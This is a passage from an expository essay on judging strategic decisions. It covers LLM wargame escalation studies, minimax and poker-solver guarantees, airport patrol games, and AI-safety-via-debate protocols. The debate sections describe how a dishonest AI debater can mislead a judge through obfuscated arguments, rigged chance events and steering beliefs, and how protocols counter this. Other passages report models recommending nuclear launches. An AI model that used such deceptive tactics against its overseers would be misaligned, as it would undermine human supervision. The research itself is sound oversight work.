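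No model in the study chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when losing. In 1962, Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba after Kennedy promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. A wargame with Payne's models would probably not have ended that way, so it would have undervalued any plan that worked by offering the enemy a way out.

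League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found much more restraint until they changed Red's instructions. Their AI players represented two nuclear powers with a border dispute. In the first version, both sides set their own goals and avoided war, though there were some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had extra tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again backed away. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

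League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the objectives a game sets rather than from the models' dispositions. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie (2026), in War on the Rocks, had blamed the training text, which they believe contains a lot about coercion and deterrence and little about de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell from their results which explanation is right. Their game also differed from Payne's because players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. If they are right about objectives, Red's instructions may affect the result more than the plan does.

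Even the language of the instructions can change a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country on the last move of a ten-round game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. In one scenario, the country was certain to win without launching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English, but in none in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 recommended one in 53% of runs in English, 13% in Japanese and 100% in French. Five of the other models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

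Touchent then told Claude Sonnet 4.6 which language to reason in. Each figure comes from 30 runs of the same scenario:

| Language of the prompt | Instruction about reasoning | Recommended a launch |
|---|---|---|
| English | None | 40% |
| English | Reason in English | 93% |
| English | Reason in Japanese | 37% |
| Japanese | None | 0% |
| Japanese | Reason in English | 80% |
| Japanese | Reason in Japanese | 7% |

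Telling the model to reason in English when the prompt was already in English more than doubled the launch rate, though few people would expect that instruction to make an adviser more warlike. Touchent's models were advising one side against a defenceless rival, not playing Red. But a staff that translates or rewords Red's briefing should check whether this also changes how Red behaves.

The obvious way to check a simulated enemy is to compare it with a real one, but *GPS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI policy analysis, and a review it cites suggest that researchers often skip this step. *GPS-Bench* finds that researchers who built earlier simulations of institutions did not test whether the actors matched the historical record. In the review, 15 of 35 studies that used AI agents to simulate people checked the agents only for plausibility. Famous crises also make a poor test, because their outcomes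 are in a language model's training data. A model that withdraws the missiles from Cuba in a simulation might be reproducing Khrushchev's decision from that data instead of predicting it.

### Cheap runs and the case for a safety case

AI players are attractive mainly because human wargames are expensive. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* describes today's games as costly and opaque, and argues that giving more people access to AI tools would widen the range of ideas in foreign policy debates. In Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), the wargaming practitioner James Moorhouse writes that a sponsor normally gets one or two runs with one group of players. With AI, a team can run a scenario thousands of times while varying the starting conditions, the enemy's choices and the dice rolls. Moorhouse would use these runs to explore the possibilities,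 then have people play fewer games on the branches that matter.

Runs that are easy to repeat can be useful even if nobody knows how the enemy will behave. In the river crossing, a staff could vary how often Red moves the reserves. With the first adjudicator's figures, the plan has a better than even chance of success if Red moves them less than half the time. The commander then knows what to ask the scouts. The staff could repeat the exercise with the second adjudicator's figures, which would lower the threshold to 20%.

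League and Dawson instead value repetition because they hope to use it to find out what causes escalation. In human games, the players' backgrounds and moods vary along with everything else, and few organizations can afford enough games to separate the causes. AI players would let researchers change one feature at a time.

Critics doubt that such games can reveal much about human enemies. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, points out that people forget things, hold grudges and care about survival, and that professional wargames study how people decide more than who wins. Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat wargaming as a search for the best response, when its purpose is to study how people think under strategic conditions. This is a strong objection to using models to predict what a particular government would do. It is weaker when a staff only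 wants to find flaws in a plan, because an opponent can expose a real flaw without playing like a sensible person, as the program that beat KataGo at Go did.

Matlin and Riedl (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, take the strictest view. They argue that no wargame that uses language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable *safety case*, a documented argument, backed by evidence that outsiders can check, that a system is safe for a particular use. They worry that in an open-ended game, the models' language determines both what each side attempts and what then happens in the simulation. The dangers they list include opaque adjudication, escalation caused by the rulings, and "decision laundering". They think ordinary benchmarks cannot establish safety here. For now, they would use open-ended wargames only to stress-test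 AI agents that influence decisions.

Moorhouse shares some of these concerns, warning that models produce rulings that sound right but are wrong, and that they depend heavily on the framing they receive. But Moorhouse relies on an experienced practitioner to check the output and take responsibility for it, while Matlin and Riedl want evidence that others can audit. Epstein's results favour Matlin and Riedl's approach, at least for adjudication, because a practitioner who reads one set of plausible rulings can't tell which would change on a rerun.

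The need for a safety case also depends on what the staff takes from the game. If the game reveals a hill from which Red's guns could hit the boats, an officer can check the hill on a map without trusting the model. The officer has no such check for a report that the plan succeeded in 62% of 10,000 runs. To support that figure, a safety case would need to show how often the adjudicator changes its ruling on the same move, how much Red's behavior changes when someone rewords its instructions, and how closely Red resembles the real enemy. The staff can measure the first two by rerunning the game, but the third requires evidence about the enemy that the staff lacks.

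Using AI only to choose branches for human players reduces this problem but does not remove it. If the stand-ins never concede, like Payne's, the players might never see a branch in which the enemy accepts a bargain, and they would have no reason to offer one.

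## Strategies with guarantees that hold whatever the opponent does

In the wargame, the river crossing's chance of success depended on how often Red moved its reserves. A staff that can't predict Red can judge a plan by the lowest success rate Red could cause. By the first adjudicator's figures, a crossing succeeds 80% of the time if the reserves are elsewhere and 20% if they are waiting. A plan that always uses the same crossing point therefore guarantees only a 20% chance of success.

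If the reserves can cover only one of three equally good crossing points, drawing lots, as described earlier, raises the guarantee to 60%, because the force then meets the reserves at most a third of the time. This holds whether the enemy commander is brilliant or careless. The evaluator now asks how badly drawing lots could do, rather than whether the middle crossing was the best choice that night, and can answer without knowing where the reserves were.

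### The minimax theorem

Red can draw lots too. If it picks at random which crossing to guard, no plan can succeed more than 60% of the time. The officer can guarantee 60% and Red can prevent anything higher, so 60% is the *value* of the game. In 1928, the mathematician John von Neumann proved the *minimax theorem*, which says that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options has such a value. If *u*(*x*, *y*) is the first player's average payoff when the players use strategies *x* and *y*, then:

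max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*)

On the left side, the first player picks a strategy and the opponent, who knows it, picks the most damaging reply. On the right side, the opponent commits first. The two sides are equal if both players may randomize. If each had to choose a single crossing point, the left side would be 20% and the right side 80%.

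The guarantee needs no model of the opponent because "min over *y*" already covers every strategy the opponent could use. Calculating it still requires the rules and the payoffs, including the odds of each deal in a card game. The guarantee applies only to the average result, and the crossing can still fail four times in ten.

### Cepheus and its certificate

In two-player limit Texas hold'em, the rules fix the bet sizes and the number of raises. The game has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) describe Cepheus, a program they announced in 2015 that comes very close to guaranteeing the game's value.

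Cepheus learned by playing against itself. On each pass through the game, it calculated the *regret* for each available action at each decision, which is how much more that action would have earned than its current strategy. On the next pass, it chose actions in proportion to their accumulated regret. Whenever an action's total regret fell below zero, the program reset it to zero, so it could return to an action that had looked bad as soon as that action became useful. The computation took 1,579 passes and 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores.

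The researchers then calculated the exact best response to the finished strategy. This had seemed impossible for a game this large until a faster method appeared in 2011. They checked the calculation on small games and against independent results for simple strategies.

The dealer has an advantage in this game. As dealer, Cepheus wins at least 87.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand on average, whoever it plays. In the other seat, it loses at most 89.7 thousandths. The value of the game to the dealer therefore lies between these figures. When the players take turns as dealer, a perfect opponent who knows Cepheus's strategy wins only 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand on average.

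Suppose that opponent played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. It would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds over 61 million hands, but the standard deviation of its winnings would be about 39,000. The perfect opponent would therefore have about a 6% chance of finishing behind. Bowling and colleagues call a game "essentially solved" when a lifetime of play is not enough to distinguish the strategy from an exact solution with 95% confidence.

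An evaluator who has never played poker and doesn't understand Cepheus's moves can still conclude that nobody will ever beat it at this game by more than about a thousandth of a big blind per hand on average. Some of those moves would surprise an expert. For example, as dealer, Cepheus almost never makes the last raise the rules allow in the first betting round, even with a pair of aces, though some strong players often do. But the evaluator has to trust the best-response calculation and make sure that the program at the table is the one the researchers tested. The guarantee covers the strategy as a whole, so it doesn't prove that any particular fold or raise was right.

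Match results are a less reliable measure. The 2009 version of the program Hyperborean lost 18.9 thousandths of a big blind per hand to Cepheus, slightly less than the 22.5 that the 2008 version lost. Against a best response, however, the 2009 version would lose 441 thousandths per hand and the 2008 version 267.

### Publishing the patrol

Police who patrol an airport must assume that attackers are watching. An and Tambe, in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*, model this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before responding. The defender commits to a randomized patrol, and the attacker learns the probabilities but not where the patrol will be on a given day.

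Suppose an airport has two terminals and one dog team. A successful attack costs 9 at the large terminal and 3 at the small one, and an attack on the terminal with the dog team fails and costs nothing. This table shows the average cost of an attack under three patrols:

| Days the team guards the large terminal | Attack on the large terminal | Attack on the small terminal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
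| 100% | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 75% | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 51% | 4.41 | 1.53 | 4.41 |

The 75% patrol has the best worst case. Even if the police published that figure, no attacker could cause more than 2.25 of damage on average, whatever the attacker's goal.

If the police know what the attacker wants, they can do better than the 75% patrol. Suppose the attacker wants only to succeed, no matter where, and so will choose whichever terminal the team guards less. By openly committing to the 51% patrol, the police steer the attack to the small terminal and reduce their average loss to 1.53. But if the attacker actually wants to do as much damage as possible, the average loss rises to 4.41. A Stackelberg solution like this relies on a model of the attacker's aims, which the 75% patrol does not need.

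### How researchers evaluated ARMOR

*Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues) describes a system that began scheduling road checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport in August 2007 and dog patrols that November. ARMOR models several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and probability. It finds the patrol probabilities that do best on average, assuming each type sees them and responds in its own interest, then uses them to draw the actual schedule at random. Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day in a fixed sequence, so an observer could predict where the next one would be.

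Three dog teams on ARMOR's weighted schedule scored higher than six teams that chose terminals with equal probability. On one Friday, the three teams scored 1.37 and the six scored −1.47. But these scores are calculated from the same payoffs and attacker behaviour that ARMOR assumes, so they show the value of its weighting only if those assumptions are right.

Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, tested how much the best strategy depends on the payoffs. Quadrupling the police's loss from a successful attack left the strategy unchanged with one or three checkpoints and barely changed it with two. They warn, however, that other errors in the payoffs could change the schedule completely.

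They also report laboratory experiments in which paid volunteers played pirates-and-treasure games modelled on an attack on a terminal. ARMOR's schedules did better than schedules with equal probabilities in every condition, whether the volunteers could see the whole defence strategy or none of it. The experiments test the assumption that attackers reason perfectly, though volunteers may not behave like terrorists.

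At the airport, seven stops in January 2009 turned up firearms, including one vehicle stop that found 16 handguns. Pita and colleagues caution that such finds do not prove the schedule was responsible, because nobody ran a controlled experiment. Nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints. Police officials and outside experts praised the system, but Taylor and colleagues had no good measure of deterrence, which would require counting attacks that never happened, and no test in which a red team tried to get through.

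Related systems have since had some of these tests. In MIRI's *Milind Tambe on game theory in security applications*, Tambe, one of ARMOR's developers, says that the US Coast Guard used mock attackers to compare its patrols before and after adopting a similar system, and found that the new patrols deterred attacks better. On the Los Angeles metro, 21 days of game-theoretic patrols caught significantly more fare evaders than random patrols plus officers' own intelligence. This is stronger evidence than the gun seizures because fare evasion is common enough to count, but it concerns a different kind of offender. The systems' developers took part in much of this research.

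### Solvers as graders of language models

A *solver* is a program that computes near-equilibrium strategies. An overseer who trusts a solver can use it to grade a language model's actions without knowing how to play the game, but grading the model's reasons is harder.

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found three recurring flaws in language models' poker: the models relied on rules of thumb, got facts wrong, and sometimes acted against their own reasoning. GPT-4o called a king and a ten a weak hand and preferred to fold, though a calculator gave the hand about a 60% chance of winning. Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that it should fold a ten and a three, but then raised. To measure these flaws, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini score written reasoning from 0 to 2 on strategic principles, factual accuracy and consistency with the action.

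They then tried to correct the flaws in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, through further training. In one version, the model imitated expert-style explanations and then learned from the results of games against itself. In Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker, its score for strategic principles rose from 0.95 to 1.89, close to the professional standard of 2. But its factual accuracy barely changed, and its loss to a near-equilibrium program over 100 games grew from 68.5 chips to 103.5. An evaluator who graded only how strategic the explanations sounded would have missed that the model's play had become worse.

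The researchers' main method, ToolPoker, trains the same model to consult a solver before it acts, and rewards it for choosing the solver's action. The loss in Leduc hold'em fell to 3 chips. In limit hold'em, the model's loss to a near-equilibrium program fell from 101 chips to 5. The language model judge gave the model's reasoning nearly perfect scores, but the solver graded only the actions. The chip totals are also imprecise, because luck typically moves the total by about 100 chips over 100 hands of limit hold'em. Dai and colleagues reduced the effect of luck by playing each set of deals twice with the seats swapped, but the sample is still small.

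Rewarding a model for matching a single action also can't teach it how often to bluff. In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) instead asked models for the probability of every action and measured the average gap between those probabilities and the solver's. If the solver bets half the time and checks half the time, a model that always bets has a gap of 0.5.

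They also turned the solver's strategy into words. They fitted a small decision tree to more than 250 million solver decisions, with at most five quantities, such as the strength of a possible straight, used at each branching point. To explain how to play a hand, their method finds another hand in the same situation that the solver plays differently, locates the branch that separates the two hands, and describes the difference as a rule.

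In one example, the shared cards were an eight, a six and a five, and the player held a ten and a nine. Facing a raise, a model without help mostly folded this hand, which the solver never folds. The rule contrasted the hand with a jack and a four, which the solver does fold. Given this rule, GPT-5.5 moved closer to the solver's mix of calling and raising.

This table shows the averages for eight model configurations on hands whose solver strategy the models had not seen:

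| What the model received | Average gap from the solver |
|---|---|
| The situation and the hand | 0.211 |
| The same, plus numerical summaries | 0.256 |
| The same, plus the hand's path through the tree | 0.173 |
| The same, plus a rule in words | 0.100 |

With the rule, the model's most likely action matched the solver's 76.1% of the time, up from 57.2%. The experiment suggests that explanations can be graded without a language model judge, by checking whether they help a reader predict what the solver does with a new hand. The solver's raw numbers did not help readers do this.

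As the pennies game showed, a small gap at each decision does not guarantee that the whole strategy is hard to exploit. Wang and colleagues therefore also built decision trees for two complete endgames and computed their exploitability exactly, which was about 0.35% of the pot in both. That figure applies to the trees, not to a language model that reads rules drawn from them.

### Where the guarantees fail

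With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the person who uses it. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them $1. If everyone tosses a coin, everyone breaks even on average and nobody can gain by switching alone. But if two of them always show heads, the third person loses an average of $1 a round by tossing a coin. The evidence for Pluribus's success at six-player poker therefore had to come from its results in play.

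In games that are not zero-sum, a guarantee may be of little use. If a buyer's limit is $100, the worst a seller can do is refuse every offer. Every strategy that stays below $100 has the same worst case, a gain of zero, so a skilled negotiator and a poor one have the same guarantee. It protects the buyer against a seller who would give up a profitable sale just to cause harm, but few sellers would do that.

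A guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the game. Cepheus's certificate does not hold if the opponent can see its cards. The 75% patrol limits average damage to 2.25 only if a successful attack on the small terminal does 3 units of damage. If it does 6, the average for attacks there rises to 4.5. In practice these numbers come from interviews with experts, and Pita, Bellamane and colleagues report in *Security Applications* that a scheduling system for air marshals may need hundreds of thousands of them. Users can also depart from the solution by overriding the schedule. ARMOR's developers allowed this so that the police could respond to new intelligence, though the police rarely used the option.

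Finally, a strategy that is safe against every opponent may win little from weak ones. Cepheus won 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand from a 2011 program, while a best response would have won 106 thousandths. But Cepheus won 87 thousandths per hand from the strongest fifth of regular visitors to its website, more than professionals usually aim for against weaker players.

How much a defender should give up for safety depends partly on how often the opponent returns. An and Tambe point out that a terrorist attack is rare, carefully planned and very harmful, so the defender has little data to learn from and a strong reason to limit the worst case. Poachers return repeatedly and do less harm each time. Rangers can use records of past poaching to predict poachers' behavior, and can correct a bad prediction the following month.

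### Spending limits, reversible steps and mandates

Outside games, an overseer seldom has a solver or reliable payoffs, but can still limit the harm a bad decision does. For example, if a company gives its purchasing agent an account that holds $1,000 and cannot be overdrawn, it can't lose more than $1,000 from the account, whatever the sellers do. This guarantee is in one respect stronger than that of a minimax strategy, because it holds even if the agent is incompetent or dishonest.

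The limit has to apply to total spending, because a cap of $100 per purchase still allows the agent to lose $5,000 over 50 purchases. Even a limit on the total protects only the money in the account, so the agent could still reveal the company's plans to a supplier. The company also gives up large bargains, such as parts worth $8,000 offered for $5,000.

Reversible steps also limit losses. If the company can return a part within 30 days, a bad purchase costs only the postage if someone notices the problem in time. A buyer who never learns the seller's limit may not realize there is anything to reverse. In the river crossing, the officer could send a small patrol first and withdraw it if it met the reserves. This puts fewer soldiers at risk, but it may show the enemy where the main force plans to cross, and withdrawing the patrol won't undo that.

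A mandate sets out what the agent may decide alone. For example, it might allow the agent to buy listed parts from approved suppliers for up to $100 each, and require permission for anything else. Unusual decisions then go to an overseer, who may understand them less well than the agent does. The mandate offers little protection if the overseer approves every request, and the company loses good deals if the overseer refuses whatever is unfamiliar.

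As with the walk-away price described earlier, an agent can stay within all of these limits and still make poor decisions.

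## Debate between opposed advisers

To find out whether a decision within such limits was good, an overseer could hire a second adviser to attack the first one's advice, and then judge only their argument.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. One system, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of either point, but can assess each one once a debater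 raises it.

### One line of play as evidence about the whole tree

Irving and colleagues compare debate to the game of Go. If a strong program recommends a move, a novice can't tell whether it is good. But the novice can ask a second copy of the program for the best reply, ask the first copy to answer that, and continue until the game ends and the novice can count the score.

The quality of the recommended move depends on the whole tree of possible continuations, and this game follows only one path through it. That path is still evidence about the rest of the tree, because both players avoided the branches where they expected to lose. A complete proof of the chess mate in ten described earlier has to cover about 20 trillion lines of play, while a debate about the same claim shows the judge only one.

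The judge can ignore the moves along the way because the players are already judging them. If both sides play perfectly, the final score shows whether the recommended move wins, because whichever side is winning after that move can keep the win against every reply. Irving and colleagues note that judging the moves themselves would be much harder for an amateur.

Competition between advisers also lets a judge go beyond NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If both advisers can solve any problem, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle every question in PSPACE, including who wins the lamp game with many switches. For example, suppose Alice claims a count of the primes among the first 1,048,576 whole numbers. She must also give the count for each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. They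 repeat this on the half he picks. After 20 halvings they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

Such a judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single step as faulty. If the computation has about a million steps, the judge reads 20 binary digits to locate the alleged fault and three more to check it.

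All this assumes that the debaters play almost perfectly and are equally strong. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she can recommend a losing move and win the game anyway. Using two copies of the same model makes the debaters equally strong, and playing two debates with the sides swapped offsets any advantage from going first. But Irving and colleagues also assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie, a claim they say only experiments can test. And the judge must be able to assess the point where the debate ends. The rules of Go make that easy, whereas an argument about a price negotiation may end with a statement about the seller that the judge cannot check.

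### What hidden cards do to a debate

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. Revealing the cards at the end of a poker hand doesn't solve the problem, because one line of play shows only one of the possible deals.

In the bluffing game, an equilibrium actor playing an equilibrium opponent loses a chip in one game out of eight and wins chips in 62.5% of games. A flawed actor who always bluffs wins chips in 75% of games against the same opponent, so a judge who watched one game with each actor would be more likely to see the flawed one win.

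Letting the debaters see the cards makes matters worse. Bob, arguing for the opponent, would call every bluff and fold against every winner. The actor's best response is never to bluff, which earns 0.5 chips per game. Every bluff would therefore look like a mistake in this debate, although the equilibrium strategy, which includes bluffing, guarantees 0.75 chips per game in the real game.

Chance events also let a dishonest debater cheat. Irving and colleagues point out that Alice could choose the outcomes in a simulation so that each looks plausible but the whole sequence is almost impossible. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a protocol from 2024 that prevents this. Alice states the probability of the next event, say 0.4. Each debater then supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The debaters add the numbers and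 keep only the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The event happens if the result is no higher than 0.4. Neither debater can control the outcome as long as the other chooses at random. If Bob disputes the 0.4, the judge samples that one event many times to see who is right.

Holland and colleagues also warn that a debate can do harm even when the verdict is correct. A debater can usually win honestly in many ways, and can choose among them to influence what the judge believes about something else. For example, an adviser might be right every time about which machine part to buy, yet always pick arguments that make one supplier look good. In their model, the information a debater conveys this way can be tiny in each round and still add up over a long debate.

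### Debating whole strategies

The protocol for chance events stops an adviser from choosing their outcomes, but the judge still sees only one sample. The advisers can avoid this limit by debating whole strategies. The first adviser submits a complete strategy with a claim about its average result, such as "bet every winner and half the losers, and earn at least 0.75 chips per game against anyone". The second adviser submits a complete strategy to play against it. The judge runs the two against each other over many simulated hands and compares the average with the claim, without assessing any particular bluff.

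Suppose the reply is "always call". The equilibrium actor then wins 2 chips half the time, loses 1 a quarter of the time and breaks even otherwise. These results have a standard deviation of about 1.3 chips. The table shows the typical error in the average for this actor and for two who bluff more often:

| Losing hands the actor bluffs | True average against "always call" | Typical error, 100 hands | Typical error, 10,000 hands |
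|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.015 |

A hundred hands are usually enough to expose the actor who always bluffs, because that actor's average would reach 0.75 by luck only about 4% of the time. But they barely help the judge distinguish an actor who bluffs 60% of the time from one who bluffs 50% of the time. If the judge accepts any average above 0.725, the verdict on either strategy will be wrong about 42% of the time after 100 hands and about 3% of the time after 10,000.

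In full-scale poker, the typical error is about 1.3 big blinds per hand after 100 hands and 0.13 after 10,000. These errors are small enough to confirm a reply that wins 3 big blinds per hand, like those Lisý and Bowling found, but too large to measure a professional's edge of 0.05. AIVAT can reduce them because the judge has the actor's strategy.

The first adviser must not be able to change the strategy once the reply is known. Such a commitment made a difference in a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, where a program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels chosen by two debaters. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but 74.4% when the liar could switch to another.

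Someone must also be able to run both strategies thousands of times, which is possible with programs but not with staff officers. The simulator has to deal the cards correctly and hide them from the replying strategy, or the second adviser could submit one that calls every bluff and folds to every winning hand. It also has to match the real situation. In the river crossing, the two adjudicators disagreed about the odds of success, so the advisers would have to debate those figures, and the judge could not use a final score to decide who was right.

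The judge's task is much easier in theory when an approximate answer is enough. *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, by Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, studies games with too many options to list, in which a short program computes the payoffs. Finding the exact value of such a game is as hard as any problem in EXPTIME. Finding it to within a fixed margin is in a much lower complexity class, which contains the problems a judge with limited time can solve by comparing one written message from each of two competing advisers.

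A short message can be enough because a good strategy need not use many options. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the opponent has 10³⁰ options, some equal mix of about 14,000 of the player's options comes within 0.05 of the best possible guarantee. A random sample of that size from the optimal mix has a positive probability of coming this close, so at least one such mix exists, though the advisers still have to find it.

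In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask how players could learn good strategies when their options are all the sentences they might say. They assume each player can consult an *oracle*, a system that returns the best reply to the opponent's past play. Playing that reply every time doesn't work, because an opponent who knows the rule can predict the next move and, in matching pennies, could win every round. In the worst case, total regret for a player who relies on a plain oracle and has limited computing time grows with the square root of the number of options.

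Adding random noise to each option's score before the oracle picks the best one solves this problem. The regret then depends on the logarithm of the number of options. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sentences and payoffs between 0 and 1, the average regret per round is around 0.26 after 10,000 rounds and 0.026 after a million, ignoring a constant factor. If both sides of a zero-sum game learn this way, their average play approaches an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues also added noise to debates between language models, which improved results in some settings. But their theorem requires an oracle that finds the best reply, which nobody has for full-scale poker, let alone conversation.

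### A referee who questions the advisers separately

In a *refereed game*, a referee with limited computing time questions two all-powerful provers who argue opposite sides. Neither prover sees the other's messages. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian proved the main results in 1997, as Kol and Raz (2014) state in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*. A referee who may ask each prover one question can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the problem, the referee can settle exactly those in EXPTIME. According to *Class Description*, a catalogue of complexity classes, the referee is again limited to PSPACE if its random choices are public.

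Private messages matter because they let the referee deal one prover a card that the other can't see. With public messages alone, the referee can add chance, such as the dice rolls in backgammon, but not hidden information. Private messages therefore let the referee have the provers play any hidden-information game with a short description and a reasonable number of moves. Such games reach EXPTIME, as the table in the section on complexity shows. If the correct side has a two-thirds chance of winning each game, the referee can have the provers play 101 games, and the wrong side will win more of them less than once in 1,000 tries.

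Questioning the provers privately also helps the referee, because a liar who doesn't know what the other side was asked has trouble making the stories fit. Detectives question suspects in separate rooms for the same reason. Forgetful provers would help even more, because a prover who can't remember earlier answers can't keep later lies consistent with them. *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (2017) reports that refereed games with forgetful provers can solve problems believed to be even harder.

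A military staff could use the same idea in a wargame, where the officers who play the enemy have usually heard the plan. The umpire would tell the adviser playing the enemy only what enemy scouts could have seen. With AI debaters, the separation would fail if each could read the other's internal activations, which Irving and colleagues suggested allowing so that intentional lies would be easy to discover. Such access is harmless in Go, where both players see the whole board, but in poker it would reveal each player's hidden cards to the other.

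Secrecy that the judge doesn't control can make judging harder. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) studies debaters who cannot see the other side's available moves. The paper's bound on the judge's error is weaker than when everyone knows the available moves, and an example shows that no rule could improve the bound in general.

Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, apply competing provers to a practical question: which of two AI models makes fewer errors? Suppose there are about a million possible inputs and the models disagree on only 40. A random sample of 1,000 inputs would miss all 40 about 96% of the time. In their protocol, the referee proceeds roughly as follows:

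1. One prover states how many disagreements there are in total and in each half of the inputs. The other prover points to any false count, and they keep halving, as in the debate about primes, until the referee can check a single input.
2. The referee draws a random number, say 17, and asks for the 17th disagreement on the list. To confirm the answer, the provers go through the same halving procedure to show that exactly 16 disagreements come before it.
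3. After collecting enough disagreements, the referee asks both provers for the correct answer to each. If they differ, the referee looks up one disputed answer and from then on believes the prover who got it right.

The referee looks up only one correct answer in total, yet will probably choose a model whose error rate is within a small percentage of the better one's. With a single untrusted prover, a referee would have to look up the correct answer to almost every input. In general the provers may need exponential time, and Canetti and colleagues show that this is unavoidable for any protocol with this accuracy, unless some problems that researchers believe are exponentially hard are actually easier. A related protocol for checking ordinary computations is already in commercial use.

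An overseer could use this method to compare two poker programs only in the situations where they differ, with a solver's strategy as the correct answer. The comparison would have the weakness seen in the pennies game, which affects every check that examines one decision at a time. For a bargaining agent or a battle plan, there may be no correct answer for the referee to look up.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

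Real advisers, unlike all-powerful provers, can't find every flaw, and a dishonest adviser can take advantage of that. Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, but to say which, he would have to factor the number. Whichever range Bob picks, Alice can split it again, and Bob will probably end up disputing a true claim.

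This is an *obfuscated argument*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such arguments also arose naturally in earlier debate experiments. It proposes letting Bob express doubt without locating the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, splits a claim into parts, and Bob, the *estimator*, gives a probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and defends that part in the next round. In the last round, a human judges the final claim. Alice earns points by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, including cases where Bob's probabilities for the parts are inconsistent with the one Bob gave for the whole.

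In the factoring example, Bob can say that each range has a 10% chance of containing the smaller factor. Alice doesn't know where it is either. Whichever range she picks, Bob's estimate will probably be off by only 10 percentage points, and after another split by only one point, so Alice gains almost nothing and Bob wins.

However, Bob can also defeat some true claims by casting a little doubt on many parts. To rule this out, the theorem requires Alice's argument to be *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the parts can change the chance that the whole is true by at most ρ × ε. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and a version from July 2026 fixes the error. An honest prover wins if the argument is stable, and an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover whether or not it is stable. The bound on the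 estimator's computation includes a factor of about 128 when each claim has two parts, but about 10 billion when it has ten, so Alice must split claims into only a few parts at a time.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probabilities with random checks. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 research papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must fail to support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one by checking a paper at random. If Alice says that only 50 do, a single miscounted paper is enough to overturn the claim, and Bob's chance of finding it is one in 50. Bob may object that such an argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses at once.

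In general, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a false part at each level, where ρ is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. With three levels and ρ = 4, he catches a lie at least once in 64 debates on average, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching it. Li and colleagues prove that this works for every question, not just on average, and that honest play is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol that uses the human only for verdicts can need substantially fewer human judgments.

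### Splitting a strategic claim into parts

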